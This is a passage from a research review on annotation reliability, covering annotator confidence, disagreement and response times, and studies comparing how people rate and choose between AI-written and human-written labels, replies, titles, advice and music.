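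Different reasons for answering "no" call for different remedies, so it would help to ask evaluators for their reason, with options such as "I need more context", "I'm not sure what the question means" and "several emotions fit equally well". Guessing the reason can cost workers money. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites a study in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although unclear instructions or uninformative items were more likely the cause.

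### Does confidence track disagreement?

If low confidence is a sign of ambiguity, people should disagree more about the items they feel unsure of. The strongest support comes from *Emotion Ratings* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2021), in which three master's students judged whether each of 700 English sentences was emotional or neutral and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 3. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.34 overall. It was about 0 at the lowest confidence level, 0.03 at the middle level and 0.39 at the highest.

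Students in this study tended to be more confident when they rated the emotion as stronger. On the 304 sentences that all three students called emotional, the correlation between a student's confidence and intensity ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.64. Nobody gave a sentence both the highest intensity and the lowest confidence. A student who is unsure about a mildly irritated sentence may therefore be reporting that the irritation is faint, rather than that the sentence has two readings.

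Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five annotators decide whether a statement follows from a description, contradicts it or does neither, and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. They used 225 descriptions and repeated the task with the matching photographs. These were the mean confidence ratings:

| How the five annotators split | Descriptions | Photographs |
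|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5.39 | 5.41 |
| 4–1 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| 3–2 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| 3–1–1 | 4.82 | 4.69 |
| 2–2–1 | 4.75 | 4.62 |

Evaluators were more confident on unanimous items than on 3–2 splits, by more than one standard deviation, so confidence carries information about disagreement. But even on the most divided items, average confidence was well above the middle of the scale. A rule like "drop every answer below 4" would leave most of the disagreement in the data.

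In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators' confidence was almost unrelated to how much they disagreed. Three annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective) and said whether they were "not at all", "partially" or "entirely" certain of each score. The correlation between their combined certainty and the differences between their scores was −0.09 (p = 0.125), so certainty accounts for less than 1% of the variation in disagreement. A correlation of that size across 1,000 texts would have a p-value of about 0.004, so the calculation probably covered only around 300 of them.

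The choice of scale may explain part of the contrast with the other two studies. One Estonian annotator scored 391 texts at exactly 0 and 234 at exactly 100, but the other two annotators didn't use the endpoints this way. Two people who agree that an article is fairly subjective could be 30 points apart even if neither feels any doubt. This is less likely with yes-or-no answers. For emotion labels, confidence would probably track disagreements over forced choices better than it tracks differences in accuracy ratings, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

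### Being sure and being right

Evaluators are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. When they say they are 80% sure, they should be right about 80% of the time. With a scale from "very unsure" to "very sure", researchers can only check whether evaluators are right more often when they feel surer. Both checks require a task with known answers.

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts. Each pair had one text by a person and one by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Participants said which text was human and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A random half learned after every pair whether they had been right.

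Without feedback, people were correct 55.4% of the time overall, but less than half the time when they gave the highest confidence rating. Each extra point of confidence went with about 13% lower odds of a correct answer, after adjustment for other factors. With feedback, overall accuracy rose to 65.1%, and the most confident answers were much more accurate. Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups (4.3 without feedback and 4.2 with it), so feedback mainly changed which answers people felt sure about.

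People without feedback seem to have mistaken readability for a sign of human writing. They were far more likely to be right when they had found the human text easier to read. Someone who applies such a rule consistently has no reason to feel unsure, even when it gives the wrong answer.

People who evaluate emotion labels usually get no feedback either, so a high confidence rating is weak evidence that they have read the writer correctly. They may do better than Milička's participants, since they have practiced reading emotions all their lives. Researchers could check this by testing whether confident evaluators choose the writer's label more often on ISEAR.

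### Disagreement and response time

Disagreement between annotators is the most common alternative to confidence as a sign of ambiguity, and it doesn't require anyone to judge their own ability. But it depends on who the annotators are. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with an unstated part, annotators labelled batches of about 185 texts under the same guidelines. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 and 0.69 on two batches, while annotators 3, 4 and 5 had 0.28 and 0.22 on two others. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the annotators rather than the texts.

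Disagreement can also be temporary. Two of Gailit and colleagues' annotators rescored 250 texts after four months, including 220 on which one annotator had been more than 50 points away from the average of the other two. Their original scores for these texts had been only weakly correlated, but their new scores had a correlation of 0.68. Each annotator's new scores correlated less with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42) than with the other's new scores. Some improvement in agreement was inevitable because the researchers had picked the most extreme disagreements. Still, texts that truly supported opposite readings should have continued to divide people. One annotator suggested that after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity in the next.

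The pattern of disagreements can help separate ambiguous texts from careless work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, annotators of Setswana political texts confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair, in both early and late batches. The researchers think this reflects the texts themselves, which often criticise indirectly. Agreement later fell because annotators confused all the labels more often, which looks more like tired or hurried work.

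Response time is another option and requires no extra question. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, analysed 2,100 decisions about whether high-school students had shown they understood a mathematical idea. Three experts judged each one and split on 10%. The split decisions took nearly one standard deviation longer, and the correlation between response time and disagreement was 0.32.

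Raw response times are messy. The median here was 4.1 seconds and the longest was over 24 hours, presumably because someone left the page open. Burleigh cleaned the data in three steps:

1. Cap each annotator's times at their own 95th percentile, which limits the effect of breaks.
2. Express each time relative to that annotator's mean and standard deviation, so that slow readers don't make every item look difficult.
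3. Take the median of the three annotators' times for each decision.

Longer texts take longer to read, so researchers should compare response times only between texts of similar length. A quick answer can also be wrong. Milička's participants answered faster when they felt confident. This was also true of those who received no feedback, whose most confident answers were the least accurate.

### Asking models how sure they are

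Language models can report confidence too. Burleigh asked three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability that each of their own decisions was correct. All three gave lower probabilities on average where the experts had split. Claude Haiku 4.5's average fell from 91% on unanimous decisions to 83% on split ones, and GPT-5.4-nano's fell from 82% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell only from 99% to 98%, and it used only three values across all 2,100 decisions, so its answers were of little use for finding hard cases.

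As annotators, these small models matched the experts' majority on 88% to 92% of decisions, and three larger models from the same companies matched it on 91% to 93%. The cost ranged from $0.30 to $9.49 per thousand decisions. Because the experts agreed unusually well on all seven criteria in this study, the figures probably overstate how well models would do on emotion labels. The models' confidence may also be linked to expert disagreement for a simple reason, such as long conversations being harder for both models and experts. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models with up to 27 billion parameters and found that model uncertainty tracked human uncertainty only weakly.

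### Texts that divide both people and models

Another approach is to give the same texts to many models and see where they disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, and drew 100 texts for each task. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 (Mistral 7B) and April 2026 (GPT-5.5), labelled all the texts. The three authors, all PhD students, also labelled them, using the same written instructions (the codebook) and without discussing difficult cases.

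The authors' agreement with each other varied widely between tasks. Alpha was 0.87 for attacks on opponents and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, where one difficulty was deciding whether routine thanks and praise count as emotive. In the seven tasks with higher agreement, the authors' average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with the authors. In the other seven, the authors' average was 0.28 and those models' averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. The newer models therefore agreed with the authors about as well as the authors agreed with each other.

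People and models also tended to disagree on the same texts. To measure disagreement between models, the researchers used Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. With 13 models, one dissenter gives 0.14 and two give 0.26. The averages were:

| | Authors unanimous | Authors split |
|---|---|---|
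| Seven tasks with higher agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven tasks with lower agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

In a second test, the researchers set aside one author at a time and compared the models' labels with that author's. In the higher-agreement tasks, the models matched the author on 89% of texts when the other two authors agreed, and on 66% when they didn't. This is weaker evidence because when two people disagree on a text, the third person's answer is hard to predict, so even an ideal annotator would match it less often.

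The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each did one task with 20 texts, the ten on which the models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. The workers also disagreed more with each other on the texts where the models had agreed least, with a Gini impurity of 0.38 compared with 0.24 on the other texts. Average alpha with the authors was 0.20 for the workers and 0.33 for the models, and the models agreed with the authors more than the workers did in 11 of the 14 tasks.

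A clearer codebook made a large difference in the one task where the researchers tried it, identifying discussion of an adversary's domestic politics in advice to US leaders during Cold War crises. They added definitions, rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the researchers, measured by alpha, rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them, although Mistral 7B and another small model got worse. The researchers wrote the new rules and had already labelled these texts once, so some of their improvement may have come from familiarity. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test because they were randomly assigned to the old or new codebook. Disagreement among them, measured by Gini impurity, fell from 0.42 to 0.29. Their agreement with the researchers rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance because the two groups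 had just 10 and 12 workers.

The study's main weakness is that its authors were also its human coders. They knew what they hoped to find, and they weren't specialists in most of the topics. They also had no training or practice round, so a trained team would probably have agreed more and been harder for the models to match. GPT-5.5 helped draft the codebooks, which may have made them easier for models to follow.

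To check several of these points, Nakamura and colleagues had five specialists label 20 texts each in two of the tasks. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models had agreed, and 60% where the models were divided. In three further tasks with the original researchers' codebooks, the strongest models again agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The main pattern is therefore unlikely to depend on the three authors.

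The researchers tested whether six features of the texts, including length, rare words and negation, were linked to disagreement. Only length was linked to disagreement between the authors, and none was clearly linked to disagreement between models. They suspect that a text is ambiguous only in relation to a particular rule, as with the parliamentary thanks. Disagreement doesn't prove that a text has two defensible labels, because a difficult text with one right answer could also divide people and models.

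A team with only one model could run it repeatedly and look for labels that change, but this works only for some models. When Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times each, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label on 41% of the texts the authors had disagreed on and 11% of the others. Four of the models showed no clear difference.

### Reporting sure and unsure answers separately

Researchers who collect confidence answers often use them to filter labels. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), for example, gives each label a confidence score from 0 to 1 so that users can remove doubtful ones. About 13% of its labels scored below 0.7.

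Filtering answers by confidence can make data look more reliable than it is. Troiano and colleagues changed every "emotional" answer to "neutral" unless the student had been fully confident. The number of sentences on which all three students agreed rose from 392 to 486 out of 700, but the number they all called emotional fell from 304 to 56. Much of the new agreement came from giving most sentences the same label. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, rose only from 0.34 to 0.40.

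Dropping unsure evaluators from a comparison of labels causes a similar problem. The ambiguous texts lose the most answers, and the evaluators who remain on them are the ones most willing to say "yes". It is better to keep everyone and report the two groups side by side. With invented figures for 1,000 evaluations, the results might look like this:

| | Sure | Unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
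| Mean rating of the model's label | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Mean rating of the human label | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Model's preference share | 66% | 52% | 62% |
| Agreement on the choice (kappa) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

In this example, unsure evaluators split almost evenly and agree no more than chance would predict, so many of them were probably guessing. Dropping them would raise the model's share from 62% to 66% and hide that nearly a third of the answers show hardly any preference. If the unsure group instead had the same share and kappa as the sure group, the confidence question would mostly measure how cautious evaluators are. Low kappa with high ratings for both labels would suggest that evaluators found both reasonable, as in the response-set model.

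A few cautious people can give most of the unsure answers, so researchers should also compare each evaluator's unsure answers with their sure ones. Burleigh made the same correction for slow readers. To find ambiguous texts, researchers can count how many evaluators were unsure about each text, although this count will be rough with only three evaluators per text.

It is also possible to give unsure answers less weight. Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, divide each answer into belief, b, and uncertainty, u, which add up to 1. They combine two people's answers with the formula

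b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

Suppose one evaluator picks the model's label with an uncertainty of 0.2 and another picks the human label with an uncertainty of 0.5. The combined belief is (0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 0.67 for the model's label and (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.17 for the human label. Splitting the remaining 0.17 evenly gives the model's label 75% and the human label 25%, whereas counting votes would give each 50%.

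On artificial data, this method recovered the true spread of labels better than majority voting or simple averaging. But the researchers had generated the data so that confidence was informative. If the evaluators were like Milička's participants who received no feedback, the method would give the most weight to the people who were most often wrong.

To treat ambiguous texts more cautiously, Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, counting all of these texts first one way and then the other. For the 300 unsure choices in the table, this puts the model's share between 46% and 76%. That range is too wide to show which label evaluators prefer, but it doesn't depend on what the unsure evaluators meant.

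## Comparisons of AI and human work that used both measures

The Michigan evaluators rated GPT-4's labels higher and chose them more often. Other researchers have asked for both ratings and choices when comparing AI and human replies, titles, advice and music. The ratings and choices sometimes favour the same side, and when they don't, the two questions are usually about different things.

### Compassionate replies

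*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with a total of 556 online participants. People read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from a person and one from GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview). They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it reflected the writer's emotional state, was compassionate and was impersonal (reverse-scored). Then they made a forced choice of the reply that better addressed the experience.

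In the first two experiments, five online participants wrote the human replies. A small panel had chosen them from a group of ten as the most compassionate writers. In the other two experiments, five trained volunteers at a Canadian crisis line wrote the human replies.

GPT-4 won on both measures every time. In the first experiment, where none of the 54 participants knew who had written what, its replies averaged 4.08 for compassion and the human ones 3.50. In the fourth, where all 58 participants knew, the averages were 3.91 and 3.41. The second and third experiments randomly assigned people to a blind group or a group that knew the source of each reply:

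| Human writers and condition | GPT-4's lead in compassion (5-point scale) | Share choosing GPT-4's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Selected writers, source disclosed | 0.27 | 57% |
| Crisis volunteers, source disclosed | 0.38 | 62% |
| Selected writers, blind | 0.65 | 68% |
| Crisis volunteers, blind | 0.83 | 74% |

Disclosure roughly halved GPT-4's lead on both measures, and the share of choices rises steadily with the rating gap. A straight line fitted to the four rows passes through almost exactly 50% at a gap of zero and rises about 3 percentage points for each 0.1-point increase in the gap, as one would expect if both answers reflected a single opinion. The Michigan gap of 0.6 on a seven-point scale is equivalent to 0.4 on a five-point scale. The line gives 61% for that gap, close to the observed 62%, but the tasks are so different that the match may be luck.

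Participants in these experiments chose immediately after rating, so their ratings and choices may match closely partly because they wanted to be consistent. The ratings also depend on which quality people are rating. In the fourth experiment, GPT-4 led by 0.55 points for caring but by only 0.24 for understanding.

### Accurate titles and appealing titles

*Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* (Sebo, Nie and Wang, 2026) compared the original titles of 50 medical articles with titles that GPT-4 wrote from their abstracts. The articles were published in 2000, well before anyone could have used a chatbot to write a title. Twenty-one researchers saw each abstract with both titles. They scored each title from 0 to 10 for how well it represented the abstract, which the study calls accuracy, and for how much it made them want to read on. They then picked the title they preferred overall,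 which makes it possible to check which of the two scores their choices followed more closely.

| | GPT-4's titles | Original titles |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Mean appeal | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Preferred overall | 61.8% | 38.2% |

All three measures favour GPT-4, but its lead in accuracy is three times its lead in appeal. The researchers also express each lead as an odds ratio, θ, which compares the odds that the two kinds of title score above any given level. It was 4.4 for accuracy and 1.7 for appeal. Under the model they fitted, the chance that GPT-4's title outscores the original with the same rater and article, counting ties as half, is roughly

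θ(θ − 1 − ln θ) / (θ − 1)²

which comes to 73% for accuracy and 59% for appeal. If the raters had simply chosen the title they found more accurate, GPT-4 should have won nearly three-quarters of the choices. Its actual share of 61.8% is much closer to the prediction from appeal.

The two measures also disagreed for some individual raters. None of the 21 raters gave the original titles a higher median score for accuracy, yet five chose the original titles more often. Only three raters had equal medians, so at least two of those five had given the original titles a lower median score. A preference share from this study is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of accuracy, even though both measures favored the same source overall.

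Two of the raters have the same initials, city and field as two of the study's authors, who would have known that one title in each pair came from GPT-4. This can't explain the overall result, because even if both had chosen GPT-4's title all 50 times, the other raters would still have chosen it 58% of the time. The age of the original titles is harder to rule out as an explanation, because title styles have changed since 2000 and GPT-4 presumably writes in a more recent style.

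### A difference that may only be noise

Ratings and choices can also seem to conflict when one of them is less precise. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared two sets of advice on 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. One set was the published advice of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The other came from GPT-4, which had seen one of his answers as an example of style. The pilot study recruited 187 people: online participants, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy. Participants did not know the sources. Some rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7, while others saw both pieces and chose the more useful one.

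GPT-4's ratings were only 0.11 points higher, which was not a significant difference, but people chose its advice 57% of the time, significantly more than half. These results do not necessarily mean that the choices revealed a preference that the ratings had missed.

GPT-4's lead in the ratings was 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.30. Under Thurstone's model, a lead of 0.08 predicts that people would choose GPT-4 52% of the time, and the ends of the interval predict 45% and 58%. They chose it 57% of the time, so the two results are compatible. Because different people did the rating and the choosing, the results can't match because participants wanted to be consistent.

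### Choosing between two empathy scores

*Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* is the closest parallel to the Michigan study because its assessors judged labels. For each of 20 essays, three co-authors had to choose which of two scores better reflected the empathy expressed. Both scores ran from 1 to 7 and averaged six feelings, such as sympathy and tenderness, from a scale by the psychologist Daniel Batson. A majority of the co-authors chose the model's score for 18 of the essays. The study collected no separate ratings to compare with these choices.

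The crowdsourced scores came from the essay writers themselves, who had read a news story and then filled in a questionnaire about their own feelings. One writer whose "heart just breaks" for the victims of a war had a score of 1.0, while Llama 3 gave the essay 6.4. Another wrote a flat summary of a mining disaster and had a score of 7.0, while Llama 3 gave it 1.83. These writers may have filled in the questionnaire carelessly, but someone can also feel a great deal and write a flat summary. The assessors judged what the essay expressed, which gives an advantage to a model that has seen only the essay. GPT-4 had the same advantage on ISEAR.

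The 20 essays had the largest gaps between the scores, where careless answers are most likely to turn up, so the model's success there probably doesn't carry over to ordinary essays. Another part of the study supports this. The researchers trained a small model, RoBERTa, to predict writers' scores for new essays. When it was trained on writers' scores alone, its predictions had a correlation of 0.536 with the scores writers gave. Replacing the writer's score with Llama's wherever the two differed by more than four points raised the correlation to 0.589, but replacing every score lowered it to 0.483. Llama's scores seem to be better than the writers' own in the extreme cases and worse elsewhere, at least for predicting what writers report.

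The assessors weren't told which score was which, but as co-authors they presumably knew what result the researchers hoped for. The gaps between the scores were so large that anyone who expected the crowdsourced scores to be erratic could often have guessed which ones they were. An outside group judging a random sample of essays would give a much better estimate of how often people prefer the model's score.

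### Choosing a source before reading anything

Participants in Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) chose between a human and an AI before seeing any reply, whereas in all the comparisons so far people chose between two finished pieces of work. They imagined themselves in a situation, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, and then picked from two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI". They then saw a reply that really came from the source they had picked, and rated it on a seven-point scale for qualities such as empathy and comfort. They never saw what the other source had written.

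The AI replies in the first, second and fourth studies came from GPT-4o. In the fourth, people described six of their own experiences and chose a source for each, knowing that they would later receive replies to two of them.

| Study | Participants | Choices of a human source | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online participants | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
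| 2 | 196 students | 57.8% | 0.83 (empathy) |
| 3 | 195 students | 62.1% | 0.18 (empathy) |
| 4 | 148 online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 (empathy) |

People chose human empathy and then rated AI empathy higher, which the researchers call a paradox. The two results don't contradict each other, because people were choosing the source of a future response but rating a text they could already see. Someone may want a person to respond to their grief because a person can care about it, and still think the AI's reply is better written.

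The difference is especially clear in the third study because it reused situations and replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments. When people in those experiments read both replies and knew their sources, they chose the AI's 57% or 62% of the time, depending on who wrote the human replies. When Wenger and colleagues' students had to pick a source before reading, they chose the AI only 38% of the time. The participants and some of the wording also differed between the studies.

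People rated the AI only in situations where they had chosen it, and they may have chosen it where they thought it would do well. A side-by-side comparison avoids this problem. The ratings also didn't cover everything that might matter when people choose a source. Wenger and colleagues note that the AI's replies had no robust advantage over high-quality human ones in how authentic they seemed or how connected people felt to the responder.

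Preferences also varied by person and topic. In the first study, a quarter of participants chose the AI on most trials. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated whose advice they would prefer on ten topics, on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). The average was 62.87, and the preference for human advice was strongest for dating and relationships. Technology and software was the only topic where the average rating favored AI advice, at 46.08.

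The main experiment by Meincke and colleagues put both kinds of choice to comparable people. They randomly divided 642 online participants into three groups, and each person saw five of the ethical dilemmas:

| What participants saw | Question, in brief | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma only | Would you prefer to receive advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT? | 27.4% |
| Dilemma and both pieces of advice, with sources | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
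| Dilemma and both pieces of advice, without sources | Which advice is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

The first two groups both knew which option was the AI, yet the AI's share differed by 19 percentage points. The researchers suggest that people object less to AI advice once they have seen how good it is. That may well be right, but the groups also answered different questions. The first said what they would like to receive, while the second judged which text was more useful. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add a fourth group that reads both pieces of advice, with their sources, and then says which adviser they would rather hear from.

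The Michigan evaluators compared finished labels without knowing the sources, so neither study is a reason to distrust their preference share. But the share can't predict whether people would want a model to label their own messages, because they might refuse even if they thought its labels were better.

### Preferred music and effective music

People can also give different answers about two finished works even when both questions use the same format. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2026) had 152 online participants listen to four one-minute instrumental clips, two meant to be calming and two upbeat. One clip in each pair came from the music generator SunoAI and the other from a producer at a wellness music company, both made from the same written brief.

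After each pair, listeners said which clip they preferred and which conveyed the intended emotion better. They could answer "neither" or "unclear" to either question.

| | AI clip | Human clip |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 51.2% | 43.1% |
| More effective | 33.9% | 58.9% |

People were almost evenly split on which music they preferred, but a clear majority found the human music more effective. Both questions had people compare clips, so the gap must come from the content of the questions, not from a difference between ratings and forced choices. Among people who preferred the human clip, 89% also found it more effective, while only 55% of those who preferred the AI clip found the AI clip more effective.

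There were only four clips, and much of the human lead in effectiveness came from the upbeat pair. Among the third of participants who weren't told the clips' sources, 51% found the AI's calm clip more effective than the human one, but only 12% said the same of its upbeat clip. However, the AI clip did better on preference than on effectiveness in both pairs (69% against 51% for the calm pair and 39% against 12% for the upbeat one), so the difference between the questions doesn't depend on a single clip.

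Listeners' beliefs about the source make the preference figures harder to interpret. The group without labels had to guess which clip a person had composed, and for the calm pair only 14% guessed correctly. Of those who preferred the AI's calm clip, 94% thought a person had composed it. The researchers suggest that people who seemed to prefer AI music really preferred music they believed was human-made.

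That reading is plausible but hard to establish from the guesses alone. Most of the group thought the AI's calm clip was human music, including many who didn't prefer it. People may also have liked a clip first and then assumed a person made it. The other two groups, which received either true or swapped labels, provide better evidence that beliefs affect preference, because listeners with swapped labels preferred the AI clips more often. Judgements of effectiveness didn't differ significantly between the groups.

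Guesses like these could affect emotion labels too. An evaluator who isn't told the source may still decide that "anger, disappointment" sounds like a chatbot. Asking evaluators to guess the source at the end of the session would show how common this is, though they might base their guess on which label they liked.

### Seven questions about the same pair

If the text people prefer isn't always the most effective, it makes sense to ask about several qualities separately. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, did this for answers to search queries. They hired 34 writers to answer 301 queries using passages that a search engine had found, and gave GPT-4o the same passages and instructions. For each query, the resulting collection, CrowdRAG-25, has a human and an AI answer in each of three formats, a bulleted list, an essay and a news article.

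For 65 of the queries, 420 crowd workers compared answers in pairs. Five workers judged each pair on seven questions about which answer was better in some respect. The researchers used these choices to rank the six answers to each query and graded them from 6 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Which response... | Human answers | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| better answers the query? | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| is easier to follow? | 3.1 | 3.9 |
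| has a more consistent writing style? | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| looks at more aspects of the topic? | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| explains things more in detail? | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| is clearer about how different views fit together? | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| is better overall? | 2.8 | 4.2 |

GPT-4o leads on every line, but two of its seven leads, for the range of aspects and the amount of detail, are not statistically significant. The results also varied somewhat between styles, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o's essays led the human ones by 1.6 grades for consistent style but by only 0.4, which was not significant, for ease of following. An overall preference for its essays would not show this difference.

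The researchers measured how closely the answers to different questions matched, using a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The lowest correlation was 0.18, between ease of following and the number of aspects covered, and the highest was 0.57, between the two questions about coverage. Overall quality correlated most with how well a response answered the query (0.52) and least with consistent style (0.36). The same workers answered all seven questions about a pair, which would tend to make the answers more similar, so the low correlations are good evidence that people can tell these qualities apart.

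None of the seven questions measures whether an answer is true. The researchers list "better answers the query" under correctness, but they left out factual correctness because workers would have had to check each response against its sources.

The question about overall quality was also the only one without a neutral option. Workers who saw no difference in detail could say so, but they had to choose one response as better overall. That choice could reflect any of the other qualities or none of them.

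### How the wording changes a choice

The studies of music and search answers compare questions about different qualities. A stricter test would keep the items and task the same and change only the wording of the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with paths in a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One path may have earned more points so far while another shows better decisions, so people asked "Which path do you prefer?" could judge by either.

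The researchers replaced that question with versions meant to steer people towards particular standards. Choices moved in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some of the standards and settings. Wording can change which option people choose, but not reliably. It is unknown whether the effect would be larger or smaller for emotion labels. Driving paths have a score that players can learn, whereas people evaluating emotion labels have to decide for themselves what makes "annoyance" better than "anger, disappointment".

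Accuracy may not decide a choice even when it is the most important influence. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how different features affect users' choices between AI responses. Judged accuracy had the largest effect, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. A user with average tastes who didn't reject both responses would choose one with a perfect accuracy score of 10 over an otherwise similar one with a score of 7 only 57% of the time. Users' tastes in format also differed. The average user would choose a response with a table 54% of the time, but 42% of users preferred the response without one.

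For labels, this means a difference in length or detail could easily outweigh a small difference in accuracy. It also means researchers can't treat similar-sounding questions as interchangeable. For example, an evaluator who reads the comment about the cancelled show may pick "annoyance" when asked which label is more accurate, because the writer sounds only mildly cross. They may pick "anger, disappointment" when asked which label they like, because it is more informative. They may say a person when asked which source they would choose to receive labels from, whatever they think of these two labels.

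The Michigan study's question, "Which do you agree with more?", is vaguer than any of these. Most evaluators probably took it to mean accuracy, especially as they had just rated both labels for that. But some may have chosen the label closer to how they would feel if the show had been cancelled on them, and others may have chosen the fuller description. The 62% share measures agreement in this loose sense. Randomly assigning evaluators to "agree with", "more accurate" or "like more", with the same texts and labels, would show how much of GPT-4's lead depends on the wording.

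## Experiments on the effect of a known or guessed source

Someone who knows that an AI produced a label may judge it partly by what they think of AI. In the compassion experiments, disclosing the source roughly halved GPT-4's lead. The Michigan researchers hid the sources to avoid this problem, but evaluators can still guess, and a guess may affect their answers in the same way.

Researchers label a text or picture with a source such as "AI generated", sometimes falsely, and measure how the label changes people's judgements.

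### The same text under different names

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, compared human texts with texts from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The models rephrased Wikipedia introductions, summarised news articles or argued for a position. Crowd workers saw one human text and one AI text and chose the better one. Some saw no source names, some saw the true names, and some saw them swapped, so that the AI text appeared as "Human Generated" and the human text as "AI Generated". Each cell of this table comes from about 1,800 choices:

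| Share choosing the AI text | True names | No names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 35.2% | 51.2% | 68.4% |
| Summaries | 39.2% | 55.0% | 76.5% |
| Persuasion | 36.3% | 51.1% | 68.4% |

Labeling the rephrased text as human raised its share from 51.2% to 68.4%. But the human text beside it was then labeled as AI, so the rise may combine a bonus for the text labeled human with a penalty for the text labeled AI.

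Workers who saw no names first guessed which text a person had written. They were right about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion, and 57% of the time for summaries. If they treated their own guesses like source names, the AI's share should be

share = r × (share with true names) + (1 − r) × (share with swapped names)

where r is the proportion of correct guesses. This gives 51.8%, 55.3% and 52.4%, close to the actual 51.2%, 55.0% and 51.1%. The fit is weak evidence that guesses work like names, because the shares without names are roughly halfway between the other two anyway.

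The formula also shows that guesses about the source distort a preference share only if evaluators take one source's labels for human more often than the other's. Zhu and colleagues' workers chose the text with the human name about 67% of the time, averaged over true and swapped names. Suppose the Michigan labels were equally good and evaluators favoured the one they believed was human just as strongly. For GPT-4 to get 62% of the choices, about 85% of evaluators would have had to mistake its label for the human one. If 60% made that mistake, its share would be 53%. Guesses could have moved the Michigan result by a few points, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

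Later experiments mostly found smaller effects in the same direction. The AI lost 15 or 16 points in Zhu and colleagues' three tasks when people were told the true sources, compared with 11 or 12 in the compassion experiments and about 7 for ethical advice. The texts and questions differed, so these figures don't show that people are becoming more tolerant of AI.

### Larger penalties for worth than for liking

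Two studies of pictures show how much the penalty depends on the question. Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed 149 people 30 paintings, all AI-made, and randomly marked each one as human-created or AI-created. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, did much the same with 119 people and 28 images. The table gives the drop in ratings under the AI name as Cohen's d, the difference divided by a standard deviation:

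| Quality rated | Bellaiche and colleagues | Horton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary worth | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Skill | – | 0.48 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | – |
| Complexity | – | 0.36 |
| Emotion | – | 0.27 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | – |
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Brightness | – | 0.21 |

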